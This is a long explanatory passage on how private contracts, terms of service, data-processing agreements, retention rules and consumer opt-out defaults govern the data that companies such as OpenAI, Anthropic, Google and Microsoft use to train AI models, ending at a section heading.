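# Private contracts and terms of service as rules for AI training data

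## The contracts that cover AI training data

Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) models by running a computer program that processes a very large body of text, images, audio or video and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model can predict or produce similar material. Other people created most of that material. Whether a developer may use it depends partly on legislation, chiefly copyright and privacy statutes, and partly on private contracts. Companies negotiate a few of these contracts, but most are standard forms that one side writes and the other accepts by clicking a button or using a website.

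These contracts matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such a company typically runs a consumer chatbot, sells access to businesses, crawls the web and buys data from suppliers. It can therefore have two nearly identical documents and be allowed to train on only one, because it got them under different contracts.

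### Where the data comes from

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* has the best official list of sources. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, and the template sets the form. Providers must report on public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from websites, user data and synthetic data, meaning data generated by other AI models. The duty began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026.

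OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a model that went on the European market in September 2026, and has an entry under every heading. OpenAI used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, along with its own crawler, GPTBot, and partnerships that can include non-public archives. It also trained on people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their settings and opt-outs. Older OpenAI models and some specialised models, a number of them from third parties, generated synthetic data. OpenAI and its vendors created further data, partly by having experienced professionals produce examples of real office work.

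Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, lists much the same sources, plus physical texts that Anthropic acquired and data from its employees' use of unreleased models. Anthropic says it trains on users' chats and coding sessions only as far as the law and its terms of service, privacy policy "and other contracts" permit. Meta trains on people's exchanges with its AI features and on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, a source that neither of the other two companies can match. The terms of its social networks therefore also govern some of its training data.

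Each source has its own contract, or in some cases none.

| Kind of data | The developer's counterparty | Governing document |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | The site's owner, if the developer accepted the site's terms | Website terms of service, or the licence on a ready-made dataset |
| Licensed archives | A publisher or other rightsholder | Licensing or partnership agreement |
| Consumer interaction data (prompts, outputs, uploads, feedback) | The individual user | The developer's terms of service, alongside its privacy policy |
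| Business customers' data | The customer firm | Business services agreement with its data-processing agreement |
| Data from paid contractors | The vendor or the individual worker | Supplier or services agreement |
| Model-generated data | Nobody, if the developer uses its own model; otherwise the other model's supplier | That supplier's terms of service |

A developer that generates training data with its own models needs no outsider's permission, but one that uses a competitor's model is subject to that competitor's terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for example, prohibit using its outputs to develop competing models. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

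Supplier agreements are the hardest of these contracts for outsiders to see. One part that is public is OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026), a set of safeguards for confidential data that OpenAI includes in its subcontractor agreements.

The published summaries seldom let an outsider connect a particular contract with a particular dataset. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the Irish research group AIAL, grades the GPT-6 Astra summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and the Claude Opus 5 summary C and D+. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls, although the template calls for domains. A site owner whose terms prohibit scraping therefore cannot learn from these summaries whether a developer took its pages. OpenAI's and Anthropic's first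 filings under California's own disclosure statute were also general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

### Four documents and how they fit together

Terms of service are the standard contract a user accepts to use a website or app. A privacy policy describes what personal data a company collects and what it does with that data. A business services agreement is the contract for paying organisations, and it usually comes with a data-processing agreement (DPA) on how the supplier may handle the customer's personal data. Website terms are also terms of service, but they matter here for the company whose crawler copies the pages rather than for the ordinary user.

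OpenAI, for example, applies its Terms of Use to individuals and its services agreement to businesses and developers, according to its *Terms & policies* page. The division dates from January 2024, when the company removed the business provisions from its general terms, as OpenAI's *Terms of Use and Privacy Policy updates* records. The consumer terms allow OpenAI to use prompts and outputs to "develop, and improve" its services, but users can opt out of training. By contrast, OpenAI's *Services Agreement* says the company does not use customer content for development by default. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) forms part of that business agreement. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) adds rules for particular products, applies to both groups, and prevails where it conflicts with the main contract.

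A person can move from one set of terms to the other without doing anything. If someone opens an account with a work email address, OpenAI may, after giving notice, transfer it to the employer's business account. The administrator of that business account can then read what the person's account contains.

OpenAI tells consumers that its privacy policy "does not form part of these Terms", and a separate clause makes the terms the entire agreement between the two sides. A user who thinks OpenAI has violated the policy would therefore have trouble suing for breach of contract on the policy alone. The training permission and the opt-out are contractual because they are in the terms themselves. Other companies make their privacy policies part of the contract, and a policy's legal status can vary by jurisdiction. Even when a policy is outside the contract, a regulator can treat a false statement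 in it as deception.

A privacy policy cannot be only a contract, because European data protection law obliges companies to inform people whose data they process even when those people are not customers, as Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Private ordering, generative AI and the 'platformisation paradigm'*. Training sets contain data about many such people. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) explained to them how personal data from third-party sources could enter training and what rights non-users might have. Anthropic later replaced the notice with a Non-User Privacy Policy, as Open Terms Archive recorded in 2025 in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. People who receive such a notice have not agreed to anything, so they have whatever rights the law gives them but no contractual ones.

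### Who agrees, and who is bound

A contract requires assent, which companies seek online mainly in two ways. Clickwrap terms require the user to click "I agree" or something similar before going on. Browsewrap terms are posted on a page of the site, usually behind a link at the bottom, and state that anyone who uses the site accepts them. Both come from the licences on boxed software. In *Why terms of service should be on your AI governance radar*, Andrews quotes Megan Ma of Stanford, who recalled the theory that a buyer accepted the licence by tearing the shrink wrap.

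US courts generally enforce clickwrap even if the user did not read it. For browsewrap, they ask whether the visitor knew of the terms or had fair notice of them, and they have often refused to enforce terms that were hard to find. Because a crawler does not click to accept terms, a site owner who wants to enforce posted terms against a developer has to show that the company behind the crawler knew about them. A site's robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers should not visit, is a technical instruction and not by itself a contract. OpenAI also relies on assent by use. Its terms provide that people agree to them "by using our Services", and they prohibit automated extraction of data.

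A contract binds only the people and companies that are party to it, a rule lawyers call privity. This leaves large gaps in how contracts govern training data. A developer that downloads Common Crawl's copy of a news site may never have visited the site, and so may never have accepted its terms, even if those terms would have bound a visitor. Similarly, when a user pastes a colleague's email into a chatbot, the user has a contract with the developer but the colleague doesn't. OpenAI deals with this second case by having users warrant that they hold all the rights and permissions needed for what they enter, which protects OpenAI against the user but does nothing for the colleague.

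The rule has exceptions, because the parties to a contract can agree to benefit an outsider. OpenAI's consumer terms do this once, in the section that limits liability, for OpenAI's affiliates, suppliers, licensors and distributors.

### What a broken term is worth

The usual remedy for breach is damages, money meant to put the injured party in the position it would have been in if the contract had been performed. A court may instead order a party to do something or stop doing it, and a serious breach lets the other side end the contract. Damages are poorly suited to training data because a person whose conversation was included in a training set in breach of the terms has been wronged but will find it very hard to prove how much money the wrong is worth. One conversation among trillions of words also adds almost nothing measurable to the model.

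Standard terms also limit how much a user can recover from a successful claim. OpenAI limits its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the preceding twelve months. Someone on a free account could recover at most $100, and someone paying $20 a month at most $240. The terms also exclude indirect losses, including loss of data. These limits apply only as far as local law allows, and people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have separate terms.

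OpenAI's main consumer terms also keep most disputes out of court. The two sides must first try to settle informally for 60 days. After that, either may start arbitration, a private hearing before a paid decision-maker whose ruling is final. Users waive jury trials and class actions, in which many people with small claims sue together. If 25 or more people bring similar claims through the same lawyers within 90 days of each other, the arbitration provider hears them in batches of up to 50. A new user can refuse arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. Disputes can still go to small claims court, and either side can go to court to stop unauthorised use of the service or infringement of intellectual property. That last exception is more useful to OpenAI, which has a service to protect from copying, than to a user with a complaint about an old chat.

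### Controllers and processors

Business contracts also depend on the distinction in European privacy law between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles the data only on a controller's instructions.

When an accountancy firm uses an AI service to summarise letters from its clients, the firm is the controller because it chose the purpose, and the AI supplier is a processor because it acts on the firm's behalf. The data processing agreement (DPA) between them records the firm's instructions. If the supplier copies the letters to train its next model without being asked to, it has chosen a purpose of its own and becomes a controller for the training. It then needs its own legal basis under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and must answer to the clients directly. If one of those clients asks a consumer chatbot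 about the same letter, the chatbot's developer is normally a controller from the start. California draws a similar line, with "service provider" as its near equivalent of a processor.

A clause in a business agreement that bans training reassures the customer and helps keep the supplier in the role of processor, which carries lighter duties.

### Contracts in place of legislation

Legal scholars use the term private ordering for rules that private parties make through contracts, licences and policies, and that a legislature might otherwise have made. Midjourney, an image-generation company, bluntly told users in its 2023 terms, "We are not a democracy." Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Private Ordering and Generative AI* that, until new rules took effect, terms and conditions "may be the most pertinent form of governance out there."

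For the 2025 version of that study, Edwards and colleagues read the terms and privacy policies that 13 AI services had in place between January and March 2023. The services included ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Baidu's ERNIE and smaller image and video tools. The researchers expected differences by size, country and type of model but found few. Almost every provider gave users ownership of what the model produced, though several, including Midjourney, also claimed a broad licence to use it. The terms of all ten services that dealt with copyright infringement in outputs made the user responsible. No provider acknowledged that infringement could arise from its own choice of training data. The privacy policies covered registration details and prompts but not personal data collected from the public internet. By the end of 2023, after Italy's data protection authority had acted against ChatGPT, 12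 of the 13 had revised their policies.

Edwards and colleagues call the overall pattern a "platformisation paradigm", in which AI providers present themselves as neutral intermediaries, as social networks do, and adopt the same practices, such as removing material after a complaint. They reject the comparison because a social network stores what its users post, whereas a chatbot generates the content itself. They conclude that providers shift risk onto users as platforms do, but are probably not bound by the duties that the EU's Digital Services Act imposes on platforms, including the duty to enforce their terms with due regard for users' fundamental rights.

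They also consider a simpler explanation, that providers give away outputs in exchange for inputs to train on, but find it less persuasive now that users can object to training. Later evidence makes this explanation more plausible than they thought, because both OpenAI and Anthropic listed user interactions among their training sources in 2026, even though users could opt out.

The study was a pilot, and its authors regard the results as qualitative. They could not obtain contracts between businesses. The terms they studied date from the first months after ChatGPT's release, and companies have rewritten them since. Some of the rules that were pending then have also been adopted, but the AI Act only requires developers to summarize their training data, not to ask the people who supplied it for permission.

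*Private Law in Unregulated Spaces* (Rowe, 2024) describes private law as the de facto regulatory framework for data-hungry technologies in the United States. Its examples include pacemakers, whose manufacturers control the data from a patient's heart while the patient has no direct access to it. Rowe observes that such contracts give a company control over data while disclaiming liability for harm. *The New Social Contracts* (Woods, 2024) goes further and compares terms of service to public law for the internet.

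Woods disagrees with Edwards and colleagues about what is wrong with the terms. They stress that people do not read the terms and could not negotiate them anyway. Woods thinks large companies now write their terms clearly enough and that Americans "are fine with the terms". He worries instead that a private agreement on this scale affects everyone, while courts mostly ask whether the two parties entered it freely. He cites no survey for the claim that people are content. For training data, the claim can be checked, at least roughly, against what users do when a product lets them choose whether their data is used.

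If contracts govern AI training data in place of legislation, it matters what they permit a developer to do with each kind of data and whether they still bind the developer when complying becomes inconvenient. It also matters whose interests they serve, since one side wrote nearly all of them.

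## The promise not to train on business customers' data

OpenAI promises business customers, but not consumers, that it will not train on their content unless they explicitly agree. Under clause 4.2 of its services agreement, OpenAI may use customer content only as necessary to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It may not use the content to "develop or improve the Services, unless Customer explicitly agrees to such use". According to ConductAtlas (2026), an independent archive of companies' terms, the agreement covers ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT for Clinicians and the API, which developers use to connect their own software to OpenAI's models.

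The current agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' *No Use of Customer Content for Training* preserves clause 4.2 as it stood in July, and the clause matches the May 2025 edition word for word. The agreement still had the January date when ConductAtlas last captured it, on 21 October.

### What the promise covers

Customer content means inputs and outputs, so the promise covers a contract that someone pastes into ChatGPT and the summary ChatGPT writes of it. It does not cover what OpenAI calls system data, such as account details, billing records, usage statistics and other metadata with no customer content in it. OpenAI can count how often a law firm's staff use a feature, and change the feature based on that count, without breaching clause 4.2.

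The clause's first sentence restricts OpenAI more than its second. The agreement defines "Services" as OpenAI's products for businesses and developers. Read literally, the second sentence's ban on improving those products would not stop OpenAI from training a consumer model on a customer's files. The first sentence would, because training a consumer model is not one of the uses it permits.

It is unclear whether OpenAI may use customers' prompts to train a classifier, a model that flags suspicious prompts. The first sentence seems to allow this because it lets OpenAI use customer content to prevent abuse, but the second seems to forbid it.

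Anthropic's promise is shorter. Under its commercial terms dated June 2025, in the extract archived by ConductAtlas, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". Its terms for schools include the same sentence. That wording plainly covers the classifier, but it applies only to training, whereas OpenAI also promised not to use customer data for other kinds of product development.

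OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) ruled out using customer content to develop or improve the services, with no exception for consent. The newer wording adds that exception, which changes nothing for customers who never consent but makes the promise depend on what counts as consent.

Customer content is also confidential information under clause 7, which lets OpenAI use such information only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations. Training on it without consent would therefore break both clause 7 and clause 4.2, which affects how much a customer could recover.

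The May 2025 edition lists the clauses that survive termination, and the clauses containing these promises, 4.2 and 7, are not among them. Usually this will not matter, because OpenAI must delete a departing customer's content within 30 days. But it may keep "abusive" content where the law requires it or to protect its services and other people. It defines abusive content as anything that violates the restrictions on the customer, including the ban on using outputs to build competing models. A former customer who wanted to stop OpenAI from training on that material would probably have to rely on the intellectual property clause, which does survive and gives OpenAI only limited rights.

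OpenAI can also change the promise by posting a new version of the agreement. It must give at least 30 days' notice if it decides "in its sole judgment" that the change materially affects the customer, and continued use counts as acceptance. A customer with a signed order form is mostly exempt from changes announced after signing. A developer who bought API access through an automated web page has the same promise today but doesn't get this exemption.

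### How the DPA works

The DPA that OpenAI (2025) attaches to the agreement covers only personal data. If an engineering firm uploads a staff list and the drawings for an unreleased pump, the DPA protects the staff list, but only clauses 4.2 and 7 of the agreement protect the drawings.

OpenAI agrees to process personal data only on the customer's documented instructions, which consist of the DPA, the main agreement and the settings the customer selects in the product. An administrator who switches on data sharing has therefore probably given OpenAI a documented instruction, even if the firm's lawyers don't know about it.

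Under a further rule that applies only to data covered by California's privacy statute, OpenAI may not combine a customer's personal data with personal data from other customers or from its own dealings with individuals, unless the customer directs it to or the statute allows it. Training a general model normally means pooling data from many sources, so this rule reinforces the no-training promise for Californians' data.

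OpenAI uses other companies, called sub-processors, to handle some of the data. The customer authorises the existing list in advance and has 30 days to object to an addition. The customer cannot block the addition, but if the two sides cannot resolve the objection within another 30 days, either may end the services that depend on the new sub-processor, and OpenAI refunds the prepaid fees. OpenAI must hold its sub-processors to comparable obligations and is liable for what they do, within the agreement's general limits on liability.

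These chains can get long. In its *Addendum Claude*, the software firm Bryter adds Anthropic to its list of sub-processors and promises customers that Anthropic will not train on their prompts. Bryter gets Anthropic's models through Microsoft's Foundry platform. Bryter's customers are relying on a promise about a company with which they may have no contract.

When the agreement ends, OpenAI must return or delete the personal data and existing copies as the customer instructs. If a law requires OpenAI to keep some of it, OpenAI must isolate that data from other processing. Neither this clause nor the 30-day rule in the main agreement mentions trained models. If personal data had wrongly gone into training, OpenAI and the customer would have to argue about whether the model's internal numbers contain a "copy" of it.

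The audit clause is the customer's main contractual means of checking any of this, and it is weak. It applies only as far as data protection law requires. Once a year, on written request, OpenAI provides its policies and other information that demonstrates compliance. The customer may also audit or inspect OpenAI up to once a year, after the two sides sign a confidentiality agreement. It must do so at its own expense and with minimal disruption to OpenAI's business. Where the law permits, OpenAI can instead provide a summary of reports by its own auditors.

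Those reports may not show whether customers' data was used for training. OpenAI (2026) says one of its audits, SOC 2, confirms that its controls meet industry standards for security and confidentiality, but a customer worried about training would want to know which datasets went into which model.

An audit's findings are OpenAI's confidential information. The customer could presumably use them in a dispute with OpenAI, since clause 7 lets each side use the other's confidential information to exercise its rights, but it could not warn other customers about them.

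### Explicit agreement and feedback

Since March 2023, OpenAI has trained on API data only from customers who opt in. ConductAtlas notes that clause 4.2 does not specify how a customer gives explicit agreement, and advises firms to check whether a product setting or sign-up page might count as agreement.

Feedback is a separate exception. OpenAI may exploit it "without restriction or compensation", and the agreement defines it only as any feedback the customer provides about the services. That clearly covers a typed suggestion, but if an employee clicks thumbs-down on an answer that quotes a client's file, it is unclear whether the answer counts as feedback too. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, as ConductAtlas records, Anthropic trains on material that a consumer gives feedback about even if the consumer has opted out. OpenAI's business agreement has no such provision, so a customer could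 reasonably argue that the conversation is still protected.

### Abuse monitoring and zero data retention

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect misuse, or longer where the law requires it or to prevent harm. The logs can contain prompts and responses. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, only a small group of authorised employees may view business customers' conversations, and only for specified reasons.

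Under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps customer content out of these logs and, on eligible parts of the API, does not store it for other purposes either. This protects a customer better than a promise not to train, because OpenAI cannot later train on prompts it did not keep.

Customers have to apply for the arrangement, and it has exceptions. Uploaded files, saved conversations and fine-tuning jobs remain on OpenAI's systems until someone deletes them. If a scan flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review. After written notice, OpenAI can also exclude particular models from the arrangement for particular customers if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep the content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that content.

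Anthropic's zero-retention option has gaps too. It excludes the usage metrics that administrators can switch on in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and Anthropic warns that it may not cover data that outside websites process during a web search. Anthropic also approves zero retention one organisation at a time, so a company with several accounts has to request it for each.

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew zero retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires prompts and responses to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform that offers these models, beginning with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said that some attacks are spread over many requests, so that no single request looks dangerous. It predicted in a risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), that the rule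 would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

OpenAI didn't follow, and in August it previewed Private Safety Processing, under which it receives a narrow safety signal while prompts stay on the customer's infrastructure or under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic announced a similar system soon afterwards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that customers will be able to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and that eligible customers get zero retention until the system is ready. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, and its discussions included every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to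 pushback from enterprises.

That article's headline overstates the case. In November 2026 the 30-day minimum was still the default for these models, including the new Fable 5.2, and Anthropic reserved the right to withdraw the temporary exemption. Consumers also gained nothing from the competition, since OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't apply to its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, according to Axios.

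Anthropic says that the rule was unrelated to training and that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. Its promise not to train did not change. But a customer whose prompts Anthropic keeps for 30 days has to rely on that promise in a way that a customer with zero retention mostly does not.

Google and Microsoft also promise not to train on their cloud customers' data without permission. All four suppliers reserve some right to keep or inspect content to catch misuse.

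| Supplier | Training | Retention | Human review | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (API, 2026) | No use to develop or improve services | Up to 30 days by default; zero retention on approval | Authorised staff, for specified reasons | Explicit agreement; feedback; legal duties; serious misuse |
| Anthropic (2026) | No training on customer content | At least 30 days for the most capable models; otherwise as agreed | Automated review by default | Explicit permission; legal duties; safety investigations |
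| Google (Cloud, late 2025) | No training or fine-tuning on customer data | Short-term caching by default; 30 days for prompts that use Google Search | Possible for prompts flagged as abuse | Customer's permission or instruction |
| Microsoft (Azure, late 2025) | No training of generative foundation models | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring | Authorised staff, for flagged content; approved customers could switch this off | Customer's documented instructions |

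### When a court wants the logs

All these contracts let the supplier keep data when the law requires it. That exception sounded routine until May 2025.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. It wanted to show that ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and it feared that evidence was being lost as users deleted their chats. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had deleted.

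The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, the small-business plan that OpenAI has since renamed ChatGPT Business. It also covered API customers, except those with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had no logs to preserve. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, the university version. Team and Enterprise customers had the same promise about training, but OpenAI stopped deleting Team customers' chats while it continued to delete those of Enterprise customers. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, although OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

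A second dispute was over whether OpenAI had to hand over chat logs. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations, a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case, but district judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sample came from consumer accounts, so it excluded conversations from Enterprise, Edu, Business and API customers.

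The two orders overrode what OpenAI had told customers about deletion, but neither allowed it to train on any data. Customers had no ground for complaint under their contracts, because OpenAI had promised to delete data only where the law allowed. Nor would the DPA always have required OpenAI to warn them. It commits OpenAI to tell customers about binding requests from law enforcement, which would not include a request from a newspaper suing for copyright infringement. A customer would have to rely on clause 7, under which OpenAI makes reasonable efforts to notify the other side before making a legally required disclosure of confidential information.

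### When a product update changes retention

A supplier can keep customers' data longer without a court order and without changing its promise not to train on that data. On 28 August 2026 GitHub (2026), the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts much of the world's software code, announced that it would merge several versions of its AI assistant, Copilot, into one. As a result, it would keep chat data "for the life of the account instead of 28 days".

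This was the last of four bullet points about the merger, in a notice that began with changes to billing. GitHub gave a month's warning, set the new product to be on by default, and told business administrators to review their settings before 28 September. Anyone who opted out would lose Copilot on GitHub's website and in its mobile app. A company that had approved Copilot believing that chats would be deleted after four weeks therefore had to choose between keeping that retention period and keeping those parts of the product.

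GitHub described the longer period as matching that of its coding agent, which already kept data that way, and the notice gave GitHub no new right to train. But a company that stores years of chats instead of four weeks' worth has far more data that a court could order it to hand over, that a security breach could expose, or that it could use if it later changed its terms.

### Government buyers

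The US government can dictate its own terms, while an ordinary customer would have to accept the vendor's as written. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget instructed federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to write contracts for AI that permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency data, or the outputs a model produces from it, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The rule applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from about October 2025. Memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, added requirements about the political neutrality of language models but did not change the training rule.

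The memorandum binds agencies rather than suppliers, so its terms take effect only once they are in a contract. The General Services Administration, which runs much of federal purchasing, approved a government edition of OpenAI's services agreement on 30 April 2026. OpenAI promises in it not to use customer content to improve its services, "to train any models" or otherwise "for commercial advantage" unless the customer explicitly agrees. It may still fine-tune a model if only that customer benefits.

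These additions resolve the doubt about the abuse classifier, because a classifier is a model. They also go further than the memorandum, which covers only non-public data and AI that is available to the public or for sale. Other advantages of the government edition are that confidentiality survives termination and that disputes go through the Contract Disputes Act, which governs claims under federal contracts, instead of private arbitration.

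But the government did worse on two points. In an earlier agreement for government buyers, OpenAI promised not to use customer content to develop or improve its services, with no exception for consent. The 2026 edition also drops the clause that lets ordinary customers ask for a court order when OpenAI discloses their confidential information.

OpenAI has already written the stricter promise and evidently found it acceptable. A private customer with enough bargaining power could ask for the same wording in its order form, which takes precedence over the standard agreement.

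### One client file in two accounts

Suppose an employee of a small insurance broker pastes a client's file into the firm's ChatGPT Business account to get a summary. The file contains the client's name and medical history, along with the broker's notes on pricing.

Clause 4.2 and the duty of confidentiality cover the whole file. The DPA covers the name and the medical history, and probably the pricing notes as far as they relate to the client. The broker is the controller and OpenAI is its processor. If the client asks OpenAI what it holds, OpenAI will refer the request to the broker. But the broker can't choose how long OpenAI keeps the file, because OpenAI lists control over retention as a benefit of Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu but not of Business.

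That evening the employee pastes the same file into a personal ChatGPT account to improve the summary. The consumer terms now apply, so OpenAI may train on the file unless the employee has turned off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting, which ConductAtlas describes. The broker's administrator cannot see or delete the chat.

The broker also has no contractual claim against OpenAI over the second copy, because its agreement covers only what enters its own account. The employee's warranty to OpenAI about rights in the file is almost certainly false, so the employee may be liable to OpenAI as well as to the broker. The client has no contract with OpenAI in either case, and the business agreement expressly denies rights to third parties. The client can complain to the broker or use whatever rights privacy law provides.

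Mistakes of this sort appear to be common. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* points out that employees turn to personal or unapproved tools when their company has no convenient alternative. A company may therefore be wrong about where its data goes. Signing in with a company account doesn't always bring an employee under the business agreement either, since OpenAI excludes its educational site, OpenAI Academy, from that agreement.

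### Finding a breach and proving a loss

If OpenAI did train on a business customer's content, the customer would probably never know. The audit clause was not designed to trace data into a model, and the public summaries of training content do not break user data down by customer. A customer could plant a distinctive invented sentence in its files and later check whether a new model completes it. A match would be strong evidence of training, but the lack of one would prove little, because models rarely memorise text that appears only once in their training data. A former employee, a regulator or disclosure in someone else's lawsuit is more likely to reveal a breach.

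A customer that did find out could claim damages, but OpenAI's total liability normally cannot exceed what the customer paid in the preceding twelve months. A firm that spends $3,000 a month could recover at most $36,000. The agreement usually excludes indirect losses, such as lost profits, but it allows them for a breach of confidentiality. Because customer content is confidential information, a firm that lost clients over the breach could claim for that loss, though still only up to the cap.

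The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so the customer would have a good argument for unlimited damages if managers had knowingly ordered the training. The cap would probably apply if an engineer had mixed business logs into a training set by mistake. All the evidence of how the breach happened would be inside OpenAI, and the customer would have to obtain it in a private arbitration that it could not bring as a class action with other victims.

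The customer might want OpenAI to stop using the model, or at least to remove the data's influence from it, more than it wants money. The agreement does not oblige OpenAI to take either step. The customer may go to court to stop infringement of its intellectual property, which would help if the content was protected by copyright. The clause on court orders for confidential information covers disclosure, so the customer might have to show that the model had repeated the customer's secrets to somebody.

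The customer can also end the agreement if OpenAI commits a material breach and does not cure it within 30 days, and doing so releases the customer from the rest of any minimum spending commitment. For a large customer, the threat of leaving is probably worth more than a claim for damages. Anthropic's customers won an exemption from the 30-day retention rule in about three months, without proving that anyone had broken a contract. But Anthropic had announced that rule publicly, and customers cannot threaten to leave over a breach they have not discovered.

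## Default settings and opt-outs in consumer products

Consumer contracts, unlike business ones, usually permit training on users' chats, and a setting in the product controls whether a particular person's chats are used. The setting applies even to people who have never opened it, so the default matters a great deal.

Consumer AI products commonly handle training on users' chats in one of four ways. Under an opt-in, the company trains on a user's chats only after the user turns training on. Under an opt-out default, it trains on them until the user turns training off. Under a forced choice with a preset answer, the user must respond to a prompt before going on, and the company has preselected an answer that the user can change. Some products offer no choice, so anyone who objects to training has to stop using them.

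For adults, opt-in consent to training has almost disappeared from the main chatbots. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reported that most of them train on consumer conversations by default. Two academic studies, one of privacy policies and one of contracts, provide more detailed evidence.

### What the policies and contracts permit

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, then followed its links and opened new accounts to find other policies and help pages, which gave them 28 documents. They coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy statute, with some from the GDPR and some of their own for AI training. A second team member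 checked each person's coding.

The researchers concluded that all six companies in the study trained on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic was still opt-in in May 2025, but it announced a change before the study came out, which they took into account. The evidence on Amazon is weaker because its written policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may review and retain interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Their summary table marks Amazon's default as "Not Specified".

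The companies differed more in how long they kept chats. All six appeared to keep at least some indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. The researchers classed Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chat data without a fixed limit. Google deleted Gemini chats after 18 months by default, and users could change that to three or 36 months. But if a human reviewer had looked at a chat, Google detached it from the user's account and kept it for three years.

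The study reports that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. One of the four seems to be Google, which did so only if a user aged 13 to 18 opted in. The other three, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, did not say how they treated teenagers' chats, and the researchers inferred that they treated these chats like adults'. That inference is reasonable for Meta and OpenAI, which accepted users from the age of 13. Amazon accepted teenagers according to the study's text, but did not according to its table. Microsoft accepted teenagers but did not train on data from signed-in users under 18. Anthropic did not accept teenagers, though it did not verify users' ages. OpenAI has since let parents manage the training setting on a teenager's linked account.

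Some of the companies also trained on data from their other products, so a person can contribute to a chatbot's training without having used it. Microsoft listed data from its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and interactions with its advertisements. Meta listed posts, photos and captions but excluded private messages. Google's policies also allowed this, but the researchers found it hard to tell whether using Google Docs, for example, produced training data for Gemini.

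*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) covers only documents that form part of the contract with a consumer in the EU. The researchers archived the terms of six services as they stood on 6 November 2025: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. Two people read each service's terms separately and answered 59 questions about them. In 57 cases one reader recorded something the other had not, and in 29 cases they recorded different answers, which they resolved with a colleague experienced in legal terms.

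Five of the six contracts permitted training on inputs and outputs and gave the user no control except an opt-out. Google's was the exception only because the permission was in a privacy policy that its terms did not incorporate, so someone who read the whole Gemini contract would not have learned about the training. Paying did not change the default on any of the services.

| Consumer product | Arrangement for adults | Position as of |
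|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Free, Plus, Pro) | Opt-out default | September 2026 |
| Claude (Free, Pro, Max) | Opt-out default; existing users got a forced choice, preset to yes, when it began | January 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot (Free, Pro, Pro+) | Opt-out default | April 2026 |
| Microsoft Copilot, Le Chat, DeepSeek | Opt-out default | November 2025 |
| Gemini | Opt-out default | August 2025 |
| Meta AI | No clear way to refuse | May 2025 |
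| Amazon Nova | No way to refuse described | May 2025 |

King and colleagues wrote that Google, like Meta, gave users no clear way to opt out, but their table lists one for Google. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* also said that users of Google's Gemini could opt out.

King and colleagues note that Apple does not train its AI on user data and that Proton, known for encrypted email, keeps no logs of what people type into its chatbot.

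### Anthropic's change of August 2025

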